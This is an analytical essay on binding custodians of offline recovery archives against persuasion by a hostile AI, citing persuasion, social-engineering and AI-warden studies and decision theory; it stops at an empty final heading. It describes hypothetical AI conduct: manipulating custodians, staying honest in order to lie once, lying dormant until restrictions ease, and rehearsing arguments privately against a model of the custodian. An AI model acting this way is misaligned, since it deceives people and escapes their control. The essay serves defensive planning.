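# Binding archive custodians in advance against persuasion by a hostile AI

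## What do archive custodians guard, and what does it mean to bind them in advance?

A recovery archive is an offline store of trusted software, hardware designs or knowledge kept for rebuilding after a disaster. It might hold an operating system's source code and the compiler that turns that code into a running program, drawings for a simple processor, or printed manuals for a waterworks. Its custodians are the people with the power to open, change, move or destroy it, or to refuse to. Before any hostile AI exists, its founders write a charter that sets out who may do what with the archive and when.

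Fire, decay and theft threaten any archive. A hostile artificial intelligence could also threaten one by giving its custodians reasons to break the charter, some of which might be hard to fault. Founders would like to know whether rules and locks they set years earlier can keep custodians following the charter while a much cleverer AI argues against it.

Almost nobody has written on this exact problem, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from bank vaults, cryptography, the ceremonies that protect the internet's master keys, legal trusts, psychiatry and experiments on persuasion. Each analogy applies only partly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds very little work on the related question of what people should do once an AI system operates outside human control, because most research has gone into prevention and into giving AI systems the right goals.

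### The archive and the people who can be asked

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a tabletop exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through networks worldwide. In all four runs, the players thought the attack had probably compromised critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery, and asked for backups they could reset it to. The exercise shows that decision-makers would want something like a recovery archive, but the agents in the scenario never communicate with anyone, so it doesn't show what would happen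 if they contacted its custodians.

Whether a reset works depends largely on where the clean copies are stored. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports a small version of this problem, in which an attack corrupts an AI agent's stored state and the experimenters try to restore it. Ordinary corruption was easy to repair. When the attack also destroyed the agent's backups, only copies in protected storage survived, because the compromised agent could not reach them. Those copies restored the agent byte for byte in all eight attacks.

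An AI can't reach an offline archive over a network, but it might reach it through a custodian. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, call such people side channels, meaning routes that go around a security protocol instead of through it. They hypothesise that persuasion would be an uncertain method even for a superintelligent system, and that trying it would risk detection. *You Can't Just Unplug Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a capable AI could flatter or mislead people into restoring it after a shutdown. It cites the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread because people clicked on attachments despite warnings. The virus is weak evidence about custodians, since a virus needs only a few careless people among millions, while an archive has a handful of keepers who expect the attempt. Separate experiments have tested how persuasive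 AI systems are.

A persuader who had a custodian's attention could ask for at least seven different things:

| Request | What a hostile AI could gain | When an honest person might ask the same |
|---|---|---|
| Open the archive | A look at the clean designs, or a chance to tamper | People are ready to rebuild |
| Connect it to a network | Direct access, with no further need of the custodian | Distant sites need copies quickly |
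| Accept new material | Corrupted code in among the trusted code | The old software has a serious flaw |
| Move it | Weaker guards while it is in transit | A flood threatens the building |
| Destroy it | A permanent end to recovery from that store | An enemy is about to seize it |
| Keep it closed | More time in which people cannot rebuild | The danger has not passed |
| Change the charter | Any of the above, later and within the rules | The charter contains a mistake |

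The importance of controlling what enters an archive is easy to underrate. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of how manufacturers recover from ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files for money), warns that attackers can corrupt backups in advance and that restoring a contaminated system can bring the intruder back. It recommends choosing a restore point based on evidence that it is clean, instead of trusting the newest. An archive that never takes in anything new avoids this problem but becomes outdated. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, every successful restore in the main set of tests also erased the one legitimate update that the experimenters had made. Losing one update is trivial, but restoring from an archive sealed for twenty years could erase two decades of security fixes, so custodians would have honest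 reasons to let updates in.

### Wrongful release and wrongful refusal

Every request in the table has an innocent version, so custodians can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful release is opening or altering the archive when that helps the adversary, and wrongful refusal is keeping it closed when people need it and opening it would be safe. Destruction counts as wrongful release because it is an extreme alteration, but for people who need the archive afterwards it has the same effect as a permanent refusal.

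A hostile AI may well prefer that the archive stay shut. If people need the clean copies to rebuild without the compromised machines, every month of delay helps the AI, and it can cause delay by encouraging caution in custodians whom the founders chose for being cautious. A charter that says only "never open" therefore protects only against the AI persuading custodians to open the archive when they shouldn't. It also causes the opposite failure, because custodians who obey it will refuse every genuine request without anyone having to persuade them.

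A little arithmetic shows how the two errors pull against each other. Suppose somebody asks custodians to open the archive, and they put the probability that the need is real and opening is safe at p. Let R be the loss from a wrongful release and F the loss from a wrongful refusal. Opening has the lower expected loss when

p > R / (R + F).

If a wrongful release would be nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, custodians should open the archive only when they are more than 90% sure that release is right. An adversary who wants it open then has to raise a custodian's confidence from, say, 50% to above 90%, while one who wants it shut has to lower a custodian's justified 95% confidence by only about five points. So the more founders fear wrongful release, the easier it becomes to cause a refusal. That may still be the right trade if wrongful release really is that much worse, but founders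 should understand it when they set the threshold.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

People who write about binding oneself usually start from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. In Samuel Butler's translation (LibreTexts, *Book XII*), she tells him to plug his men's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him to the mast. If he begs them to untie him, they must tie him tighter.

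The Sirens tempt Ulysses with knowledge. In the translation on Ellopos, they claim to know everything that happened at Troy and "all that shall hereafter be upon the fruitful earth". (The story fits the problem of AI persuasion fairly well, because information may be the best thing an AI has to offer survivors.) Ulysses frowns and nods at his crew to free him. They row on, and two of them get up and tie him with more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take the wax out of their ears and untie him.

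In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later object. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou calls this a particularly controversial device and says it comes up mostly in discussions of mental illness.

Ulysses' binding against the Sirens works for four reasons: he foresees that his judgement will lapse, he arranges the binding while he can still think clearly, his helpers ignore his later orders, and the danger ends at a known point, when the song fades out of hearing.

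Founders of an archive can bind its custodians in advance, as Ulysses had his crew bind him to the mast, but they can copy his foresight only roughly. They know that something may try to persuade custodians, but not when, through whom or with what argument. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) reports asking his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The shipmates have a decent reason to trust the earlier one, because a goddess has described the lapse in advance. Founders have no such authority to support them against a custodian who says that circumstances have changed. A custodian's colleagues are also less protected than Ulysses' crew, who had wax in their ears, because they can probably hear the same argument and look at the same forged evidence as the custodian. Keeping an archive closed may also do great harm to the people outside it, whereas staying tied to the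 mast caused Ulysses only some discomfort.

Most importantly, guarding an archive has no known end. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which cuts a rogue AI system off from the computing, networks, power and machinery it depends on, from neutralisation, which eliminates it. A contained system may still be active or may be dormant. He imagines one that hides its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that people are relaxing restrictions and then restarts the system. He thinks a contained rogue AI would likely keep quiet, and that people would find it very tempting to switch everything back on. The sure remedy is to leave restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would be almost as reliable, but he doubts anyone would do it after anything less than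 a nearly existential catastrophe.

These are thought experiments, but if they are even possible, silence is no longer good evidence of safety, which undermines a charter that says "stay closed until the danger is over". A recovery archive also exists to help replace compromised equipment with clean equipment, so custodians may have to open it while the danger is still there.

Ulysses' crew could ignore everything he said until they had passed the island, and they could tell from their position when to stop ignoring him. Custodians have to rely on a trigger condition, a fact that must hold before a rule applies or before they may open the archive. Somebody has to judge whether it holds, so a persuader can praise the rule and argue that the condition has been met.

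### Four kinds of device

A precommitment is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it burdensome to choose. Verbeek (2007) sets out a stricter definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which a person commits herself when she acts now so as to remove at least one of her later alternatives and add none. Founders have four kinds of device for removing options or making them burdensome.

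The easiest way to bind custodians is with promises and rules. Custodians might swear never to add a disc written after the founders sealed the archive, but nothing physical stops them from adding one.

A time lock is a mechanical, legal or cryptographic device that prevents an action before a set time or for a set delay. For example, an archive's vault door might open only thirty days after a custodian enters a request. The delay gives colleagues time to check the persuader's claims, but it also gives the persuader more time to keep arguing.

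Divided authority spreads a power over several people so that none of them can use it alone. For example, seven custodians in different towns might each hold a share of the key, with a quorum of five, meaning that at least five must act together to open the archive. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend such arrangements, multi-party authorisation and shared secrets, to make persuasion harder for an AI. The protection is uneven, because an adversary must win over five of the seven custodians to get the archive open but only three to keep it shut. In general, with a quorum of k out of n people, the adversary needs k people to force a release and n − k + 1 to block one, so raising the quorum by one means the adversary needs one more person to force a release and one fewer to block it.

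The remaining kind of binding is the irreversible act. Founders could sign the archive's contents with a private cryptographic key and then destroy the key. Anyone could still check the signature, but nobody could make a new one, so an altered copy could not pass for the original. Signing would not stop custodians from opening or burning the archive.

### Hard and soft commitments

A hard commitment is a precommitment that the bound person cannot undo alone, while a soft commitment is one the person can break by accepting a consequence, such as a bad conscience or a fine.

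The economics review *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) instead uses the size of the penalty to rank, from hard to soft, the devices that people use to save more or smoke less. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed deposit counts as hard, and a separate account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation" counts as soft. The review excludes devices meant to influence other people, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. An archive's bindings belong partly to that excluded group, because a custodian who visibly cannot open the vault alone is a poor target, and an adversary that knows this may not try to persuade him.

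One of their examples shows why fines count as soft commitments when the threat is persuasion. Rachel, about to start a ten-mile run, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Partway through, she believes the cost of running, C, is greater than its benefit, B, so without the contract she would walk. With it, she keeps running only if B + 1,000 > C, meaning that the gap between cost and benefit, as she sees them at that moment, is less than $1,000.

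For a custodian in her place, the gap is the net harm he believes he does by keeping the archive shut. A persuader can make that harm seem as large as the custodian will believe, up to the death of everyone he knows. It is hard to name a fine or a loss of reputation that outweighs that. Soft commitments may still help against carelessness and small favours, and a breach of a public rule is at least easy to notice.

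Bryan and colleagues add a complication that they say economists rarely discuss. Rachel may have been mistaken when she signed the contract, and she may know better during the run how hard it is on her, in which case an effective contract harms her. The equivalent for an archive is a wrongful refusal under a hard commitment, where the custodian correctly sees that people need the archive but the lock still holds.

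How hard a commitment is also depends on who is acting and when. A quorum of five is a hard commitment for a single custodian but a soft one for any five acting together, because only their oath restrains them. A time lock is hard until the delay ends. The destroyed key binds everyone, including founders who later find a mistake in what they signed.

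## Can custodians trust their own judgement when a capable AI argues with them?

A promise or a fine restrains a custodian only until somebody convinces him that keeping the archive shut does more harm than breaking his word. Nobody has tested how easily a capable AI could convince archive custodians of this. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems tried to change ordinary people's opinions, and from older experiments in which a stranger asked people at work for something they should have refused.

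### AI persuaders and people with nothing to guard

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publicly recording their plans before collecting data. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the effects below are differences from that group, in points on the same scale.

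All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

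| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average. The last row compares the coached debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, while the other rows pool AI conversations from all three experiments. In the same-experiment comparison, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. That improvement is doubtful because the debaters' own effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

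A custodian who intends to keep the archive shut starts out opposed to what a persuader wants, so the results for initial opponents are the most relevant. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could change what people do, which is harder than changing what they say. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

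Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found some evidence the other way. They also asked people to make a donation decision, after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. People judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the three groups. The results of the two experiments may differ because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to raise money, whereas Maier and colleagues studied advisers. A hostile AI would have a goal, so Hackenburg's experiment is probably the closer match. But Maier's suggests that how convincing people find an adviser may not predict what they will do.

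#### Slowing the AI down

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

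The most likely explanation is the number of claims the AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and across all the conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

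Founders might conclude that an AI should reach custodians only through something like a slow printer, fifty words at a time. That would help, but the slowed AI only drew level with the coached debaters, who themselves moved opinion by 9.7 points. It kept about 70% of its full effect. Custodians behind a slow channel would still face a persuader as good as the best humans in the study, and a more capable AI might do more with fifty words than the models of 2025 and 2026 could. (The same channel would also slow down an honest machine with urgent news.)

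Time alone reduced the effect more. In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to require a delay before a vault is opened, but the researchers took no measurements between the first day and the fifth month, so nobody knows how much of the effect would fade in thirty days. A hostile AI could also come back every day, which the persuaders in the experiment did not do.

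#### How far this carries over

The participants had no duty to keep their opinions, no rule against changing them, and at most £1 at stake. Most custodians would defend a charter harder than most people defend a view on a policy question, and they could also refuse the conversation. But nobody told the participants that thousands of people would die unless they changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI persuasion may differ when the stakes are higher, and they don't claim to know in which direction.

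Agreement with a policy also isn't a probability, so a 13-point shift in agreement doesn't translate directly into a 13-point change in a custodian's estimate that opening is safe. But if founders require 90% confidence before anyone opens the archive, a persuader who wants it kept shut may need to lower a well-informed custodian's confidence only slightly, and the experiments suggest that small shifts are easy to produce.

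### People who had a rule to keep

Nurses have rules about whose orders they follow and how much of a drug they give. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses on real hospital wards and order an overdose for a patient. Nearly all the nurses began to carry out the order. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of those who complied had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, while others never noticed.

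The second group is at least as worrying for an archive. A custodian can resist an argument for breaking the charter only if he recognises it as one. A request to connect the archive to a network would be obvious, but a request to add one correction to a compiler might look like ordinary maintenance.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment on real wards, with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult. This time few nurses complied. Simply Psychology reports the explanation that nurses could more easily justify defying the doctor when they knew what an overdose would do. JoVE, a publisher of filmed scientific demonstrations, attributes the result to the chance to discuss the decision. Both conditions changed together, and nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the eleven years between the experiments, so nobody can tell from these two experiments how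 much each factor contributed.

Founders can use both explanations anyway. Custodians are like nurses with a familiar drug if they understand what is in the archive and what a bad change to it could do. If they only hold a key, they would have to rely on whoever seemed to understand the contents better.

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Across the 21 versions combined in *Meta-Milgram*, 43.6% of 740 participants obeyed. In versions where other people pressed the participant to refuse, 10% obeyed, compared with 46% in the other versions. Pressure from others to obey made almost no difference. If custodians behave similarly, one colleague who openly refuses could protect the others, and founders should want custodians to hear each other's objections before anyone acts.

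Consulting colleagues works only if the colleagues are real. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fraud at the engineering firm Arup. Scammers used live faked video to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff on a call, and an employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transactions. Custodians who consult over a screen after an AI disaster would have the same problem, with a more capable impersonator.

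Consulting may also weaken each custodian's sense of responsibility. JoVE cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who refused improper orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. A custodian in a quorum of five can feel only one-fifth responsible, and might be a little easier to persuade than a single keeper. No experiment on archives or anything similar has measured this, but the possibility is a reason to ask every custodian for an independent decision instead of a signature under someone else's.

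#### The key-surrender experiment

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees with a script that ended in a request for the office keys. They had first given a randomly chosen half of the employees information about such attacks and how to counter them. Of the employees who received this information, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of those who didn't. Half of the visitors also claimed some kind of authority, which had no significant effect.

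The visitors were ordinary people following a script. Warning employees prevented about two-fifths of the surrenders, but more than a third of those warned still gave up their keys. An office key matters less than the key to a recovery archive, and most of these employees probably expected to get theirs back. Even so, the result is discouraging for a plan that relies on telling custodians to be careful.

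Warnings also wear off. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's later summary of his experiments for a British security research centre, reports that the improvement disappeared when more time passed between the information campaign and the attack. (The summary gives 59% instead of 62.5% for employees without the warning.) In one of those experiments, which Bullée, Montoya and colleagues describe in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, four callers phoned 48 employees and asked them to install software from an untrusted website, and 46.15% of those without a warning did so. An archive may sit untouched for decades before anyone tries to persuade its custodians, so a briefing on their first day would be almost useless by then. They would need regular reminders, and preferably unannounced practice attempts.

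People are bad at predicting this about themselves. Bullée (2017), in *Social Engineering*, notes that most people underestimate how insecurely they will behave. In the hospital research, the nurses who only answered a questionnaire expected few of their colleagues to comply, as did several of the investigators. So a founder learns very little when a candidate says in an interview that she would never give in, even though she is probably sincere. Experiments on keeping commitments address more directly whether a formal commitment would make her more reliable.

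### Persuasion or deference?

In Hofling's study, someone who sounded like a doctor gave nurses an order without arguing for it, and many of them assumed that the speaker knew best. Some writers on AI think people will comply with a hostile AI for the same reason, rather than because it argues brilliantly.

Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that we should picture a persuasive AI as a trusted adviser rather than a salesman. He imagines a politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right, sometimes when ignoring it did her serious harm. The AI then makes a false claim about a member of her staff. The claim looks like all its earlier good advice, so she has no particular reason to check it. Rushing thinks she is behaving sensibly, because trusting a very competent adviser usually works out well, and people who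 insist on checking everything will lose out to people who don't.

One reader disputed the post's title more than its conclusion. He replied that human technical advisers already have biases and goals of their own, and influence decisions without being extremely persuasive. He worried that decision-makers might become unable to follow events and feel driven to defer to an AI on every question of strategy. He thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for that. Rushing largely accepted this point about how the influence would work, and said he wasn't sure the AI would even need to be especially good at persuading. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* gives more weight to the older worry about persuasion, and lists AI that can argue people into arbitrary positions as a separate danger that could, in the worst case, affect everyone.

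One experiment gives some support to the idea that deference matters. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer thirty reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI before answering again. The AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the AI that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the AI that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%.

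People in the study tended to trust the AI from the start and to withdraw that trust only when they saw it fail. In a separate comparison, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped a human. But deference can't fully explain the AI's influence, because a conversation with it was also substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer.

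A custodian gets almost no feedback on whether an AI is telling the truth about the things that matter most. If an AI offers to help survivors after a disaster, they can check its advice on repairing a pump or treating an infection within days, and if the advice is good they will reasonably trust it more. They can't check its claim that the networks are clean, or that an old compiler contains a fatal flaw, until after they have acted on it. An AI could be honest for years about everything they can check, then lie once about something they can't. In Jones and colleagues' study, the people best able to resist scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought, which founders could take into account when choosing custodians. The participants had nothing at stake, and custodians would presumably try harder, but effort is of limited use when they can't check the facts.

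The dispute matters because the two dangers call for different rules. If the main risk is argument, founders should limit custodians' contact with any suspicious AI and give them grounds for refusing an argument they can't fault. If the main risk is deference, the threat may come from an assistant that custodians have used happily for ten years, or from a human engineer who relies on one. A ban on talking to suspicious AIs would not protect against either, so founders would have to forbid custodians to rely on any AI's claim that a trigger condition holds, however good the AI's record.

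That would sometimes mean ignoring the best available adviser during a real emergency. Custodians are better placed to do this than most people. Rushing's politician has rivals who will overtake her if she stops to check, whereas an archive normally has no competitors and can take a week over a decision. It loses that advantage once people outside are dying for lack of what it holds, which is also when someone is most likely to ask for it to be opened. Deference seems the harder of the two dangers for an archive to guard against, because custodians can recognise an argument for breaking the charter more easily than a false fact from a source they trust.

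### A second AI that warns custodians

Instead of binding custodians, founders could try to improve their judgement while the persuader is talking. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second AI model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user of suspected manipulation. The warden can't block anything, and the user can ignore its warnings.

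The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant see, which strategy to present to a company's board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's task. Without a warden, the hostile AI steered people to the decision that served its goal 65.4% of the time. With a warden, it succeeded 30.4% of the time, even though the warden was a weaker model. The warden reduced the hostile AI's success rate by between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the tasks, but by only 19 points in the hiring task, a difference that could be chance.

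The warden is a serious alternative to binding because it doesn't require founders to foresee anything. A custodian with a warden can still open the archive the moment people need it, when a lock would wrongly keep it shut. Unlike a lock, though, a warden works only on a custodian who still listens to it, so it can't stop one whom the AI has completely convinced. A 30% failure rate would be alarming if one person could open the archive alone.

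The two approaches can also work together. Take the earlier example of seven custodians with a quorum of five, and suppose that each was as easy to steer as a participant in this study and gave in or held out independently of the others. The chance that an adversary gets its way would be:

| What the adversary wants | Custodians it must win over | Without wardens | With wardens |
|---|---|---|---|
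| Archive opened | 5 of 7 | 54% | 3% |
| Archive kept shut | 3 of 7 | 95% | 36% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions. They assume that custodians decide independently, but custodians talk to each other and may all see the same forged evidence. If all seven always gave in or held out together, the quorum would add no protection, and the adversary would succeed about 30% of the time with wardens, whichever outcome it wanted. A warden for each custodian therefore helps most when the custodians also decide separately.

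Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated interactions in which AI models played the people. In 9,408 of them, the adversary, its target and any warden all came from the same commercial family of models. There the adversary succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than its target, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. The weaker warden's effect is promising for an archive, because founders could store a small, old model with the other trusted software and run it without a network. But these results are weak evidence about a much cleverer AI. The researchers found that any single simulated target predicted human decisions badly. The adversary also never saw the warden's private warnings, whereas a real one might guess that a warden was there and adapt its arguments.

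A stored warden would have its own custodians, and somebody might persuade them to update it. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so people would tend to defer to a corrupted one too. A warden would also have access only to the conversation it monitors, so it would miss a forged report that arrives by post or a neighbour who repeats what his own assistant told him.

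Even a sound warden makes people more cautious with honest advisers. When a warden was present, honest AI assistants got the appropriate decision from users 8.6 percentage points less often in the study and 14.8 points less often in the simulations. Some of this caution was harmless. People who hesitated to give the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it specific files instead, much as a custodian might copy out one drawing for a repair crew without opening the rest of the archive. The effect was worse in the investment task, because the warden encouraged some people's wish to avoid the worst case and presented sound advice as possible manipulation. Custodians whom founders picked for their caution may be especially prone to this, which would lead to a wrongful refusal.

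## When is it rational to refuse an argument that seems right?

Founders could ask custodians to decide now to keep the archive shut, however good the argument for opening it turns out to be. This decision needs no warden or lock. Many sensible people would object that the argument might be correct and that listening to it does no harm, so a custodian who plans to ignore it seems to be planning to make a mistake.

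### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good gave this objection a mathematical form in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) summarises his proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. A coherent agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and revises those probabilities correctly when evidence arrives. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

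The proof is short. Suppose an agent must choose an act a and can first look at some evidence e, which could turn out in several ways. Write U(a | e) for the expected utility of a given e. An agent who doesn't look has to pick one act for every case, and gets at best

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × U(a | e) ].

An agent who looks can pick a different act for each e, and gets

Σ P(e) × [ max over a of U(a | e) ].

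Looking at evidence before choosing can't lower an agent's expected utility, because the agent can still choose the same act whatever the evidence shows. It raises expected utility whenever some possible result would change the choice.

Suppose someone asks a custodian to open an archive, and the chance that the requester is hostile is 0.2. A wrongful release would do 100 units of harm and a wrongful refusal 10. The expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from opening and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from refusing, so without further evidence the custodian should refuse. Under the earlier rule for weighing the two mistakes, the custodian should open the archive only if the odds of hostility are below 10/100 = 0.1. Here they are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

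The requester now makes an excellent case. The custodian believes that hostile parties can make such a case 10% of the time and honest ones 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, he multiplies the odds that the requester is hostile by 0.1/0.9, which gives 0.028, and he opens the archive. If his beliefs are right, a policy of opening for excellent cases and refusing all others has an expected loss of 2.8. Of this, 2 comes from hostile parties who argue well and 0.8 from honest people who argue badly. A custodian who ignored every argument would have an expected loss of 8.

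Good's theorem applies even if the custodian is never quite sure what he has learned, because Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to people who update on uncertain information. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. The two that matter most for an archive are that the custodian knows how likely each kind of requester is to produce the evidence, and that his willingness to listen doesn't affect who comes to him or what they bring.

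### How often could a hostile party make this argument?

The custodian opened the archive because he thought hostile parties rarely argue so well. He has no records to support the figure of 10%. His experience of human fraudsters may even mislead him, since he has probably caught the clumsy ones. The right decision changes completely with the two rates:

| Hostile parties make such a case | Honest parties make such a case | Odds of hostility after hearing it | Better choice |
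|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 90% | 0.028 | Open |
| 90% | 90% | 0.25 | Refuse |
| 95% | 60% | 0.40 | Refuse |

If both kinds of requester can make the case equally often, hearing it doesn't change the custodian's odds. With the rates in the bottom row, an excellent argument is a reason for suspicion. Those rates are plausible, given that AI systems have already out-argued champion debaters. An exhausted engineer from a flooded town may explain her need badly, which a capable AI would rarely do.

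Suppose the custodian believes the rates in the top row, but those in the bottom row are true. He opens the archive for every excellent case, and his expected loss is 22.2. Hostile parties account for 19 of this (0.2 × 0.95 × 100), and the honest people he turns away for arguing poorly account for the other 3.2. Ignoring all arguments would have reduced his expected loss to 8, so listening made him much worse off even though the evidence was free and he applied Bayes' rule correctly.

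Refusal can become the better choice before he is convinced that he is outmatched. Suppose honest parties make an excellent case 90% of the time, and he can't decide whether hostile ones do so 10% or 90% of the time. The odds fall below 0.1 only if his average estimate for hostile parties is under 36%, so he should refuse if he thinks the higher figure has more than about a one-in-three chance of being right.

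A custodian can also get the rate wrong by counting only the attempt that succeeded. An AI that produces an excellent argument in one try out of ten has about an 88% chance of producing at least one in twenty tries. It could make nineteen of those tries in private, against a model of the custodian, and send only the last. If honest people try once, the odds after hearing the same argument are about 0.24, almost where they began.

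A custodian who somehow knew the true rates could still benefit from listening. With the bottom row's rates, he should refuse excellent cases and open for unimpressive ones, because hostile parties make an unimpressive case only 5% of the time and honest ones make one 40% of the time. An unimpressive case therefore lowers the odds that the requester is hostile from 0.25 to 0.03. This policy has an expected loss of 5.8, which is better than 8, as Good's theorem implies. But it works only while the adversary doesn't know about it, because a hostile AI that learned of it would start making unimpressive cases. If the AI can imitate every kind of honest request as often as honest people make it, no request will move the odds from 0.25.

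So Good's theorem still holds, but it is less useful to custodians than it seemed. A custodian with correct beliefs can safely listen to everything, and words alone from an unknown source will seldom justify opening the archive. The case for planning to ignore arguments is strongest for a custodian who might assign the wrong rates while talking to someone who wants him to.

### A custodian who is not worth persuading

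Founders have another reason to want custodians whom arguments can't persuade. An attacker has little to gain from targeting them, just as it has little to gain from targeting a custodian who can't open the vault alone. In Good's proof, the agent's plans don't affect the evidence, but here the custodian's plan affects how many hostile requests he receives.

Deterring hostile requests has limited benefit. A custodian who refuses everybody never makes a wrongful release, however many hostile requests arrive, so deterrence prevents no wrongful releases. It does spare him the attempts, which may include threats as well as arguments, and it makes any remaining evidence more trustworthy. It doesn't help against an adversary that wants the archive kept shut, and one that wants it opened may target whoever can replace him or rewrite the charter.

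Deterrence also creates a problem when it works. Suppose the custodian's reputation drives away four-fifths of hostile requesters and no honest ones. Hostile requests fall from 0.2 to 0.04 of the original total while honest ones stay at 0.8, so the odds that a requester is hostile become 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1. He should now open for anyone who asks, before hearing any argument. But if the adversary can predict this reasoning, his reputation stops deterring hostile requests and they return. To keep the benefit, he has to keep refusing people who are probably honest, or be unable to open for them.

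### What should change a custodian's mind

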